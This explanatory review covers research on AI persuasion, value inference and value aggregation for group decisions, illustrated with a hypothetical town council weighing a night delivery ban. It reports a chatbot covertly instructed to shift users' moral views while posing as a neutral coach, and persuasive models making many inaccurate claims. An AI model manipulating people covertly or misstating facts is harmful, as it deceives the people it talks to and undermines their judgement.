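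The judges' choices support the entropy measure less well. Among the five systems, DeepSeek had the highest entropy per turn but came second for focus, while Claude had nearly the lowest entropy and came fourth. The systems ranked in the same order for focus as for overall quality. Judges may have credited the better debates with more focus, in which case the 74% is weak evidence of how the values were distributed.

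Another limit is that the human debaters are trained competitors, who learn to build a case around a few principles. Ordinary residents might spread their values as widely as the models do. The main results are all for Chinese, and a small English comparison reports entropy only for whole debates, not for single turns, where the main difference lies. The labelling program found 91% of the values that human annotators had marked, but about a quarter of the values it assigned were wrong. The hand-labelled sample the researchers describe consisted of human debates, so the program might make more such errors on machine-written text, which would raise the measured entropy of that text.

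Li and colleagues don't treat high entropy as a fault, since it can also come from considering several points of view. A leaflet for the whole town might well appeal to five values, but a reply to the baker probably shouldn't, because the other four would distract from the one he ranks first. The researchers didn't ask the models to concentrate on one value, so the study doesn't show that they can't.

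### Does appealing to the listener's values change minds?

Moral reframing means arguing for a position from the listener's values, even if the speaker reached it from different ones. In a well-known experiment by Jan Voelkel and Robb Willer, conservatives and moderates supported progressive economic policies more when the message presented them in terms of patriotism, family and tradition. People seldom reframe arguments this way on their own, even for a cash prize, so a language model that did it for them might make their arguments more persuasive.

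The largest test so far is discouraging, because models told to use moral reframing were significantly less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Each model followed one of eight persuasion instructions, and participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after. The instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points relative to a control group, and an instruction to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Information about the individual participant added only about 0.4 points.

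Facts seem to explain much of the difference. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, and a model that writes about values has less room for facts. Similarly, when Alshomary and colleagues asked the six readers of the Moral Debater's arguments what had influenced their rankings, the readers chose knowledge over views 75% of the time.

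Results from ordinary online discussion look more favourable at first. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, studied ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes it. They measured how often, among the values both people mentioned, one person endorsed a value that the other opposed. An increase of one standard deviation in this disagreement over the whole conversation was associated with odds of persuasion about a third lower, but disagreement in the opening exchange didn't predict the outcome. Successful commenters didn't depart unusually far from the values they expressed elsewhere.

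Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh interpret this as commenters gradually emphasising values that matter to the other person. But persuasion could also produce the agreement on values. Their measure covers both people's comments over the entire conversation, and somebody who has been persuaded may start to echo the other person's values. The study is observational, so it can't separate the two explanations.

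People can also change their reasons while keeping their position. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 176 American liberals talked to a chatbot that argued for higher defence spending. Afterwards, 40% gave different reasons for their view, 39% kept or reinforced their original ones, and 21% became more entrenched. Most liberals in the study still opposed high spending.

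Language models can also be persuaded. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one model tried to change another's position on moral dilemmas and safety questions over ten rounds. Appeals to values changed 61% of GPT-5's stated positions, fewer than any of the other four techniques, while information changed 73%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, values changed more positions than information did, 42% compared with 38%. The ranking of techniques changed again when the researchers looked at the models' choices of action instead. Values therefore had no consistent advantage, but the size of the shifts matters if the town wants software to speak for its residents. A program arguing for the nurse might adopt the baker's view during a long exchange, even though the nurse had not changed her mind.

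Moral framing can also make a dispute harder to settle. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three US experiments, each with between 1,015 and 2,151 participants, on messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral and non-moral messages both persuaded people. The moral messages also led people to see the issue in more moral terms, which may make them less willing to compromise. The non-moral messages led people to see it in less moral terms. If the council persuades the baker that the ban is a matter of justice, he may later refuse a sensible exception for electric vans.

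### Reframing or manipulation?

There is a case for reframing even if it persuades no better than facts. An argument from values the listener doesn't share gives him no reason to agree, however sound it is. In Bench-Capon's insulin example, the dispute ended only when someone argued from the value the other side already put first. Reframing also requires the speaker to find out what the listener cares about, and people can learn to do this. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) found that students who had completed an online course called Perspectives did this more accurately than students still waiting to take it. Alshomary and colleagues say their long-term aim is to give two disagreeing parties a wider range of arguments that draw on both sides' morals, rather than to win either side over.

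The charge of manipulation is that the same technique can bypass people's judgement. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh warn that an appeal to someone's values may lower their resistance without making them think, or exploit a weakness. The risk is greatest when the speaker hides the aim. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the chatbot had instructions to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" while trying to raise users' low ratings of an immoral event and lower high ones, without saying so. Someone who thinks they are talking to a neutral coach has no reason to be on guard, so this would be manipulation whether or not the chatbot mentioned values.

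A speaker can fairly appeal to a value they don't hold. If the ban helps small shops, that is a reason for the baker to support it, even if the council's own motive was to help the nurse sleep. He can check the claim and decide how much it matters. But if the council's software made the claim up because his profile showed that he cares about small shops, it would be deceiving him. An agent like *ARGUS*, which plans around emotional triggers as well as values, is harder to defend, because a trigger can sway people without giving them a reason.

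On present evidence, false claims are the more pressing danger. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under the other instructions it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. So a typical conversation contained at least nine inaccurate claims instead of about two. The errors don't seem to have persuaded people, since telling another model to invent information made it no more persuasive.

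Private tailoring causes another problem even when every claim is true. The council could tell the baker that the ban protects small shops and tell the supermarket that it will hardly affect large ones. Each would hear only the claim that suited them, and neither could challenge the claim made to the other. Publishing every version of the argument would let residents compare them, and would inconvenience an honest council very little.

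## How can the importance of values to a person or group be estimated?

The council has to find out how the baker ranks his values before it can appeal to one he ranks highly. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri et al., 2023) divides working out what people value into three steps. Value identification finds the values at stake in a setting, for example by labelling residents' comments. Value estimation infers how much each value matters to each person, and value aggregation combines the results so that a group can act on them. Researchers estimate values from surveys, choices with stated reasons, free text and observed behaviour, and estimates for the same person can differ depending on which of these four sources they use.

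### Surveys, choices and reasons

A questionnaire like Schwartz's measures how important people consider values as ideals. Liscio and colleagues object that survey answers are often incomplete and hypothetical and don't reflect what people do. The baker might sincerely rate consideration for others as supremely important and still have flour unloaded under the nurse's window at five. A general questionnaire also has no questions about deliveries, where his priorities may be different.

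A choice between real options is closer to how people act, but several values can usually explain it. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) point out in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* that someone who installs solar panels may care about sustainability, saving money, both or neither. They studied the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, in which 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies. Of the participants, 876 explained at least one of their choices.

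The simplest method tested uses only the points that participants gave to policies. A table records which of five values are relevant to which policies, and a value's score is the total number of points a participant gave to the relevant policies. Suppose someone gives the six policies 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Cooperation is relevant to the first three and the last, so it scores 80. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six, so it scores 100 however the participant divides the points. This method therefore ranks cost-effectiveness first, or joint first, for every participant.

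The written reasons can correct this. If a participant explains a policy by mentioning cooperation but not cost-effectiveness, the program stops counting that policy's points towards cost-effectiveness. This assumes that people mention the values that shaped their choices, which seems reasonable for considered decisions but less so for habits, or for motives that people find embarrassing or too obvious to mention.

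Two evaluators then read participants' points and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, a method that combined points and reasons matched them 2.64 times as often as points alone. Counting the values in the reasons and ignoring the points did nearly as well. This gives some support for asking people to explain their choices. However, the evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both judged, and nobody asked the participants whether the estimates were right.

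### Do estimated values predict who disagrees?

A program can build a person's value profile from free text by counting the values they mention. If such profiles capture what people care about, people with different profiles should disagree more often. In *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023) tested this on 11.4 million Reddit comments by about 19,000 users. Their program labelled the comments with Schwartz's ten values and calculated each value's share of a user's mentions. They compared the profiles of pairs of users whose exchanges crowdworkers had marked as agreement or disagreement.

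The 100 tests covered five political forums, four measures of similarity and five minimum numbers of value mentions. Each test produced a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. A factor above 3 counted as evidence that disagreeing pairs had less similar profiles, and a factor below one third as evidence that they did not. Most tests favoured no difference. Only six had a factor above 3, and five of those came from the forum on Black Lives Matter.

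van der Meer and colleagues suggest that a link is easier to find on that forum because its users' profiles vary most. By their printed formula, though, the figure they cite is a measure of similarity, which would make these users the most alike. Five positive results from the same forum are also not five independent findings.

They repeated the comparison with 26 people who filled in a Schwartz questionnaire and said whether they agreed with selected posts. Most of these results were inconclusive. Adding value profiles to a program that predicts agreement from the text improved its predictions only slightly.

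These results are weak evidence against a link between values and disagreement, because the profiles count how often a user mentions a value, not whether the user endorses it. Part of the training data recorded whether a text was for or against a value, but the researchers merged the two labels. A user who praises tradition and one who attacks it can therefore have the same profile, even though they're likely to disagree. The subject of a forum also affects which values its users mention. People with the same values can still disagree about facts or the best means to an end. When the researchers read some of the pairs that contradicted their hypothesis, they found exchanges with no apparent appeal to values.

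### Learning values from behaviour

Observed behaviour shows what people do when their choices have consequences, but it also reflects habit, a lack of alternatives and mistakes. A driver who enters the city centre at five every morning may do so out of habit or because his contract requires it. If he takes a slow route, he may prefer it or may not know a faster one. Liscio and colleagues cite the objection that a program can't infer both a person's rationality and their values from actions alone.

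*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Andrés Holgado-Sánchez and three colleagues, sets this problem aside by assuming that agents choose rationally according to their values. An agent's overall score for a course of action τ is

A(τ) = w₁A₁(τ) + w₂A₂(τ) + … + wₘAₘ(τ)

Here Aᵢ(τ) is how well the course of action τ serves value i, and wᵢ is the weight of that value. In the paper's example, a traveller chooses between a city route and a motorway. Efficiency is the negative of the travel time and sustainability is the negative of the fuel used, so less time and less fuel give higher scores.

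| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Score with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This traveller gives efficiency twice the weight but still takes the slower motorway because it saves a lot of fuel. The weights also depend on the units. If the traveller measured fuel in units half as large, the fuel scores would double, and the weight on fuel would have to halve to leave the choice unchanged.

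The method first learns the grounding, which here is a reward function for each value that says how well each single step, such as driving along one road, serves it. People compare pairs of trips with respect to one value at a time and say how much better one is than the other. The program converts differences in alignment into a number between 0 and 1 with the Bradley-Terry model:

y = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′))

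For sustainability, the motorway scores 0.69 when compared with the city route, and two equally sustainable trips would score 0.5 each. A neural network adjusts its rewards until its predictions match these comparisons. The researchers ask how much more sustainable one trip is, not just which one is, because the weights combine amounts. They don't learn the grounding from behaviour because someone who always picks the best of three options never reveals how they rank the other two.

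The second step uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from what an agent does. The program starts with an estimated set of weights, calculates how an agent with those weights would act, and compares how often that agent and the real one take each action in each situation. It then changes the weights to reduce the difference and repeats.

The researchers tested the method on two simulations. In one, firefighters balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives above all else). In the other, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. They measured accuracy as how often the learned model and the true one gave the same result on 1,000 random pairs of courses of action.

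| | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used for each value | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Accuracy with learned grounding and true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| Accuracy with learned grounding and learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |

These figures show that the algorithms work when their assumptions hold. The simulated agents combined their values exactly according to the formula, and the program received the precise frequencies of their actions instead of estimating them from a sample of trips. A council could not ask residents for thousands of comparisons per value. The researchers prove that a few well-chosen comparisons could be enough if the rewards depend linearly on known features, but they note that this is usually not known in advance.

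### How much does one choice reveal?

Suppose an observer knows the two routes' scores and sees a traveller take the motorway. Let w be the share of the total weight that goes to efficiency, so that sustainability gets 1 − w. The motorway costs 0.3 more in time and saves 0.8 in fuel, so the traveller prefers it if

0.8(1 − w) > 0.3w

This holds whenever w is below about 0.73. The traveller might care only about fuel, weigh both values equally or give efficiency two thirds of the weight.

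On a second trip (invented here), the same traveller takes a fast route that saves 0.5 in time and costs 0.5 more in fuel, which requires w to be above 0.5. Together, the two choices place w between 0.5 and 0.73, so efficiency matters more to this traveller than sustainability, although the first choice might have suggested the opposite. A third choice would narrow the range only if the value of w at which its two routes are equally good fell between 0.5 and 0.73.

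Sometimes no available choice can distinguish one set of value weights from another. One group of simulated drivers in Shanghai gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The program estimated these weights as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, yet drivers simulated with the estimates took the same routes, apart from ties. Driving on faster roads in the simulation also tends to use less fuel, so weight can shift from efficiency to sustainability without changing the best route. The error would matter if saving time no longer meant saving fuel, for example if the city allowed only slow electric vans into the centre. The program would then wrongly predict that these drivers would see some benefit in the rule.

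### Different weights or different meanings?

So far the observer has known what the traveller means by sustainability. Without that knowledge, even a complete record of behaviour may not be enough. Consider two drivers:

- Ana counts only fuel as sustainability and gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability.
- Ben gives the two values equal weight, but he counts travel time as well as fuel towards sustainability, because a van that stays on the road longer adds to congestion.

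If E is a route's efficiency score and S is its fuel score, Ana's total is 2E + S. Ben's is E + (E + S), which is the same. They will make the same choice between any two routes, so we can't distinguish their values by observing their trips, however many we observe. But they would respond differently if someone convinced them that longer trips don't add to congestion. Ben might change his mind, while Ana never thought that longer trips mattered to sustainability.

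A direct question about sustainability would distinguish them. If two routes use the same fuel but one takes longer, Ana considers them equally sustainable, while Ben considers the shorter one more sustainable. This is a good reason to learn the grounding from comparisons about one value at a time before looking at behaviour. However, the method learns a single grounding from experts and applies it to everybody. If the experts count only fuel, the program will wrongly conclude that Ben cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. It would make the same kind of mistake about the two people who disagree over Tzeng and Dignum's polluting factory.

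### From individuals to groups

A town with thousands of residents may not want a separate set of weights for each, but a single set could misrepresent most of them. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, look for something in between. As in the model of societies mentioned earlier, everyone shares one grounding, but each group has its own weights. Three measures, each between 0 and 1, show how well such a model fits:

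- Coherence is how often the shared grounding agrees with people's own comparisons about a single value.
- Representativeness is how often a group's weights correctly predict its members' overall preferences.
- Conciseness is how often the two most similar groups would disagree. If it is 0, at least two groups have the same preferences and one of them is unnecessary.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extends the model to sequences of actions. Its program first finds a coherent grounding, then minimises (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness). The formula includes conciseness because giving everybody their own value system would maximise representativeness without summarising anything.

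The program finds the groups by alternating between two steps. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their preferences, then adjusts the shared grounding and every group's weights to fit the new membership. It also learns how an agent with each group's weights would act, and asks people to compare examples of that behaviour. Without these extra comparisons, a model can fit the original ones and still recommend poor actions in situations the original ones didn't cover.

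The researchers tested this on a smaller version of the firefighter simulation and on a simulated car that balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort.

| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 15 | 28 |
| True number of value systems | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found, over ten runs | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Representativeness | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Coherence, by value | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.75 to 0.89 |
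| Conciseness | 0.05 | 0.04 |

An existing algorithm adapted for comparison reached a representativeness of 0.92 and 0.89, so the improvement is clear for the firefighters and small for the car. Using about five groups predicted 91% of the preferences of people who actually had fourteen value systems among them. The groups are therefore a useful summary, but it would be a mistake to treat them as real factions. The two closest groups differed on only about one comparison in twenty, and in some runs two groups acted identically.

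The lowest coherence score, 0.75 for comfort, is more worrying. All the simulated people shared the same idea of comfort, yet the learned grounding contradicted a quarter of their comparisons about it. In a real town, the same score could mean that residents disagree about what comfort is or that the program has learned it badly, and the score alone wouldn't show which.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues applied their earlier version, which handles single decisions, to real data on choices between train journeys. They examined whether the learned value systems reflected the purpose of a trip, such as shopping or business. A match would show that the groups capture something real, but not necessarily lasting values, because the same person may pay for a faster train to meet a client and choose a cheap one at the weekend.

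### What adding up leaves out

The linear formula has the advantage that anyone can read the weights. It also assumes that enough of one value always makes up for a loss in another, as in the averages discussed earlier, and it can't represent everyone who accepts such trade-offs. Suppose the council considers three options, with invented scores:

| Option | Livelihood | Health |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 1 | 0 |
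| Full ban | 0 | 1 |
| Ban from midnight | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Many residents would choose the third option so that neither the baker nor the nurse loses everything. But no set of weights ranks this compromise first. If livelihood has weight w and health has weight 1 − w, the compromise always scores 0.45, while the better of the other two options scores at least 0.5. A program that inferred weights from a resident's choice of the compromise would still return some weights, but they would predict that she prefers one of the other two options.

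This model also can't represent people who oppose a value, because its weights can't be negative. The weights also stay the same in every situation. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests letting them change under stated conditions, so that a driver could favour efficiency on the open road and sustainability in crowded districts. A neural network could combine the values in more complicated ways, but it would be harder to interpret. Setting weights for each condition seems the better first step for a town, since residents could read the weights and object to them. This wouldn't help with the midnight ban, because that problem arises within a single situation.

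### Asking people to reflect

People can sometimes say which explanation of their behaviour is right. Liscio and colleagues imagine Amber, who takes part in an online consultation about pandemic rules. Her estimated value system differs noticeably from the group's, so a software agent looks for the reason. The list of values may omit something she cares about, or the program may have misread her comments. The agent could ask why she supported a particular proposal, which is easier to answer than how much she values freedom in general. Similar questions could reveal that Ben counts congestion as part of sustainability, or that the driver at five o'clock has no choice.

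Deciding whom to ask is harder. In the energy study, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues proposed starting with the participants whose choices implied a ranking most different from the one their written reasons implied, and asking them whether the program had understood those reasons. They simulated the replies using annotators' existing labels. The estimates improved no faster than when the program picked participants at random, partly because the method tended to select people who had written very little. In Amber's case, the agent starts asking because she differs from the group. If only dissenters have to explain themselves, some may decide it's easier to agree, so a council would do better to question a random sample as well.

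Asking people to reflect on their values can also change how important those values are to them. Liscio and colleagues welcome this, because they think people discover their values partly by deliberating with others. After talking about the nurse's sleep, the baker might rank health higher. His later answer may be the better guide to what he would defend on reflection, but it doesn't show that the first estimate was wrong. The council should keep both answers and the questions it asked, because a leading question could have produced the change.

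## What can be done when people and communities hold different values?

Suppose the council now has an estimated value system for every resident. The town has only one centre, so the council has to combine these value systems. How hard this value aggregation is depends on whether residents differ in how much weight they give a value or in what they think it means.

### Four friends and a car

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing. The friends care about power (here, control over where to go and when), tradition and safety. Each friend gives the three values weights that add up to 1, and uses a decision matrix to rate both options on every value from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). The second friend, for example, gives safety a weight of 0.6 but rates the private car only 3 for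 safety, because he thinks he drives badly.

Multiplying each rating by its weight and adding the results gives each friend's score for the two options. The last column instead uses the friends' average weights, which are 0.35 for power, 0.275 for tradition and 0.375 for safety.

| Friend | Private car and sharing, own weights | Private car and sharing, average weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 and 1.0 | 7.0 and 1.0 |
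| 2 | 3.6 and 4.4 | 4.05 and 3.95 |
| 3 | 2.1 and 5.3 | 2.1 and 5.15 |
| 4 | 1.0 and 7.0 | 1.0 and 7.0 |

The first friend rates the car 7 and sharing 1 on every value, and the fourth does the reverse, so changing the weights cannot bring them closer. Only the second friend changes sides. He now narrowly prefers the car, although sharing had the higher average in the friends' original scores, 4.4 to 3.4.

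A method for settling such disagreements therefore has to combine people's interpretations of a value as well as the weights they give it. Combining interpretations can also go wrong. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of respect at a funeral, which calls for black clothes in Western cultures and often white ones in Asian cultures. Averaging the two interpretations would produce a dress code that neither group recognises.

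### The nearest consensus

Lera-Leri and colleagues look for the value system that is closest to everyone's. They first find consensus ratings and then, separately, consensus preferences over values. For a single number, such as the weight of safety, the program picks the x that minimises

(Σ kᵢ |xᵢ − x|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here xᵢ is person i's number and kᵢ is that person's influence, which is usually the same for everybody. The exponent p determines how much large gaps count. The four friends give safety weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, which lead to these results:

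- With p = 1, the program minimises the sum of the gaps. Any weight from 0.3 to 0.4 does this, because the gaps always add up to 0.5.
- With p = 2, the answer is the mean, 0.375.
- As p approaches infinity, only the largest gap counts. The answer is halfway between the extremes, 0.4.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian, after Jeremy Bentham, and p = ∞ egalitarian, after John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. In this example, 0.4 satisfies both principles.

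Residents' values conflicted in the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) combined the estimated value systems of 795 residents. Each resident had a ranking of five values and a matrix of ones and zeros showing which values were relevant to which of the six policies.

| Exponent | Consensus ranking | Consensus matrix |
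|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | Cost-effectiveness and nature tie for first, the rest tie for last | All zeros |
| p = 2 | Cost-effectiveness, then nature, then the rest | The share of residents who linked each value to each policy |
| p = ∞ | All five values tie | 0.5 everywhere |

Only the middle row is of much use to the council. It shows, for instance, that 45% of residents linked leadership to the policy of letting the municipality take charge. No value reached 50% for any policy, so p = 1 made every entry zero. With p = ∞, one resident with a 1 and another with a 0 were enough to fix an entry at 0.5, regardless of how the other 793 answered.

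Lera-Leri and colleagues used the European Values Study to aggregate 34 countries' preferences between religiosity and permissiveness, and the result depended on the exponent p in their formula. With p = ∞, only the largest gap counts, so religiosity gets 0.58, halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22, regardless of how much influence populous countries are given. With p = 1, giving populous countries more influence lowers religiosity from 0.504 to 0.444 and reverses the ranking of the two values. The researchers advise decision-makers to plot the results for many exponents before choosing one, because the same p can give a result close to the utilitarian one on one dataset and close to the egalitarian one on another.

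### Are the ethical labels earned?

Minimising the sum of the gaps maximises total welfare only if each person's loss is proportional to the gap. If losses grow with the square of the gap, the utilitarian answer is the mean. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues assume squared losses and minimise their sum. They suggest that the result could be considered egalitarian, but by the usual definitions it is utilitarian.

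How people judge outcomes they did not choose is an empirical matter, and Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, tested it on public budgets. Suppose a voter's ideal is to split a budget 50, 30 and 20 between three departments. Three common models of preference each favour a different alternative:

| Alternative | Sum of gaps | Straight-line distance | Lowest ratio to the ideal |
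|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 30, 29 | **18** | 12.7 | 0.82 |
| 43, 40, 17 | 20 | **12.6** | 0.85 |
| 43, 26, 31 | 22 | 13.6 | **0.86** |

Amster and colleagues ran 82 polls in Israel and analysed 1,778 responses that passed attention checks. None of the five models they compared consistently predicted most people's choices. Both kinds of distance in the table require people to treat budget increases and cuts alike and to treat all departments alike, but fewer than 10% of participants did both. Almost 90% answered as if an outcome gets worse the further it moves from their ideal in a given direction. Although budgets are not value weights, these results are a reason to doubt that a distance between value systems measures anyone's welfare.

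The term "egalitarian" is also misleading because the formula protects whoever is furthest from the consensus on a single entry, who need not be badly off. A wealthy resident with eccentric views can determine the result, while a poor resident has no influence on it if their views are typical. The formula also gives less weight to someone moderately misrepresented on every entry than to someone badly misrepresented on one. "Median", "mean" and "midpoint of the extremes" would be more accurate names for the three results.

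### Keeping the decisions close

*Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) offers guidelines for choosing an aggregation method. The first step is to check whether people understand each value the same way. If their interpretations differ slightly, a program can combine them. If their interpretations are opposed, as when one person links security to gun control and another to owning a gun, the paper recommends reconciling them first, finding several consensuses, or splitting the value into "public security" and "personal security". Splitting turns a disagreement about what security means into one about how much weight each value gets, which is easier to aggregate.

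They recommend an exponent of p = 1 when participation is high and representative, p = ∞ for decisions that matter greatly to a minority, such as replacing stairs with ramps, and values in between to correct for low turnout. In Paris, 137,622 people, about 6.5% of residents, voted on the city's participatory budget in 2023, and wealthier people tend to be over-represented in such votes. But a higher exponent gives more influence to unusual views, whether or not the missing people hold them. Giving more influence to participants from under-represented districts would correct the bias more directly. Likewise, p = ∞ helps wheelchair users only if their value systems are the outliers.

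Their most useful proposal is minimal decision divergence, which says that the shared value system should lead to decisions as close as possible to those each member's own system would produce. Distance between value systems is a poor substitute, because a modest change in weights reversed the second friend's choice, while the first friend would have made the same choice with any weights.

Aggregating ratings and weights separately can even overturn a unanimous decision. Suppose Ana and Ben compare two versions of the night ban, with these invented numbers:

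| | Weight of livelihood | Weight of health | Version A: livelihood, health | Version B: livelihood, health | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5, 1 | 4, 7 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1, 5 | 7, 4 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3, 3 | 5.5, 5.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

Both prefer version A, but averaging their value systems strongly favours version B. Ana rates B highly for health but hardly cares about health, and the average combines her rating with Ben's concern for it. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves a related result: when moral judgements depend on context, a broad class of aggregation methods violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires a group to prefer one option to another if every member does. The paper likens this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the pooled data.

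A program that measured distance by decisions would avoid the mistake with Ana and Ben. Abia Alonso and colleagues have not built one yet and expect such tailored methods to need more data and computing power than general ones.

### Several agreements

Liscio and colleagues point out that a single consensus may represent nobody if people cluster around different positions. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues therefore let a group reach several agreements, so that each subgroup agrees on how to interpret and weight the values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* also divides people into groups, but they all share one interpretation of each value.

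Every person has a software agent that knows their decision matrix, their weights and two confidence bounds, which state how far they are willing to concede on each. The procedure has four steps:

1. Two agents form a link if their matrices and their weights are closer than both people's bounds.
2. Each agent moves its numbers a little towards those of the agents it has links with, and a little back towards its owner's original numbers.
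3. The agents check their links again. They drop those that now exceed a bound and add any that have come within reach.
4. The pull towards the original numbers shrinks over time, until all agents with a direct or indirect link share the same numbers. Each such group is one agreement.

In step 2, an agent resists changes more strongly on the values its owner cares about. Its loss from a change is ((new number − original number) / (1 − value weight))². The first friend gives safety a weight of 0.2 and the second gives it 0.6, so the second has four times as much influence on the group's safety ratings. The group settles on a safety rating of about 3.1 for the private car, compared with a plain average of 3.5. Giving people more say on what they care about seems reasonable, but it also rewards exaggeration. A friend who claimed a weight of 0.9 would have 64 times the first friend's influence.

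The bounds determine which friends end up in the same group. The straight-line distances between the friends' matrices range from 4.7 to 14.7. If everyone sets a bound of 7 on the matrices and a loose one on the weights, the third friend is linked to the second and fourth, and the first is linked to no one. The three linked friends agree on ratings that favour sharing on every value, while the first keeps the car.

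With a bound of 8.2, the first friend is also linked to the second, and all four reach a single agreement in favour of sharing. By the method's formula, the agreed matrix is about 8.6 away from the first friend's original matrix, which exceeds the bound. This can happen because the agents compare their current numbers with each other's, not with their own original ones. The problem definition requires an agreement to lie within every member's bounds, so the procedure needs an extra check.

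Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say that the bounds implement minimal decision divergence. But the bounds limit the distance between value systems, and even a small distance can reverse a decision.

### Energy policy and European values

The researchers applied the method to 876 participants in the energy consultation and to 36 countries in the European Values Study. They calculated the distance between every pair of value systems, then used those distances to set the same bounds for everyone.

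| Bound | Groups of residents | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of the distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | Not tested |

They prefer the eight groups for the energy data. The average distance between two members' matrices is 0.84 in those groups, compared with 2.47 when everyone is in a single group. The groups' priorities also differ, with one ranking becoming a major energy supplier to the Netherlands first and another ranking it last. With 45 groups, most people are in one large group and many others are each alone in their own.

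They report a substantial improvement in individual utilities over the earlier method. Some of this is automatic, because smaller groups always fit their members better and a separate group for every resident would fit perfectly. The comparison also uses squared loss, which only the new method minimises. A fairer test would compare each group's ranking of the policies with the points its members gave them. The matrices record only whether a value is relevant to a policy, which is a weak basis for ranking policies.

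One of the two groups of countries is mostly Eastern Europe, with Italy and Portugal, and leans towards religiosity. The other is mostly Western Europe and leans towards permissiveness. The paper states that the religious group judges both divorce and same-sex parenting more favourably. This is probably a labelling error, since Lera-Leri and colleagues' figures for the same survey show the opposite pattern. All the judgements are negative in Georgia, where 94% call religion important, and positive in Denmark, where 24% do.

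Nobody asked the participants how far they would concede, although the method is supposed to respect those limits above all. Every agent could also contact every other agent, so the studies don't test the privacy that a decentralised method is supposed to provide.

### Division, and rules that bind everyone

Putting like-minded people together could entrench their differences. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues reply that segregation is not permanent, because agents can keep discovering new neighbours. That is true of the software, but once a group's members share the same numbers, nothing inside the group draws them towards outsiders. How the council uses the groups probably matters more. It could use them to find disagreements that an average hides, or it could design electoral campaigns for particular groups, as Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest, which would give residents fewer arguments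 in common.

Separate agreements also don't settle a matter that requires one rule. Súdwest-Fryslân could adopt different energy policies in different areas, but a council can't both allow and forbid vans on the same street at eleven at night, so it would still have to choose between the groups' preferred rules.

Voting is one way to choose between conflicting values, and developers of language models already rely on something like it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a program fits a single scoring function to all their answers. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that when people disagree, this amounts to a voting rule. Under idealised conditions, that rule is the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

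The Borda count favours compromises. Suppose three of five residents rank no ban first, a ban from midnight second and a full ban last, while the other two rank the midnight ban first, the full ban second and no ban last. With two points for first place and one for second, the midnight ban beats no ban by 7 to 6, even though a majority prefers no ban. But the result depends on the list of options. If someone adds a five-minute ban that everyone ranks just below no ban, first place is worth three points and no ban wins by 11 to 9. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models are prone to this problem because they generate many near-copies of the same answer.

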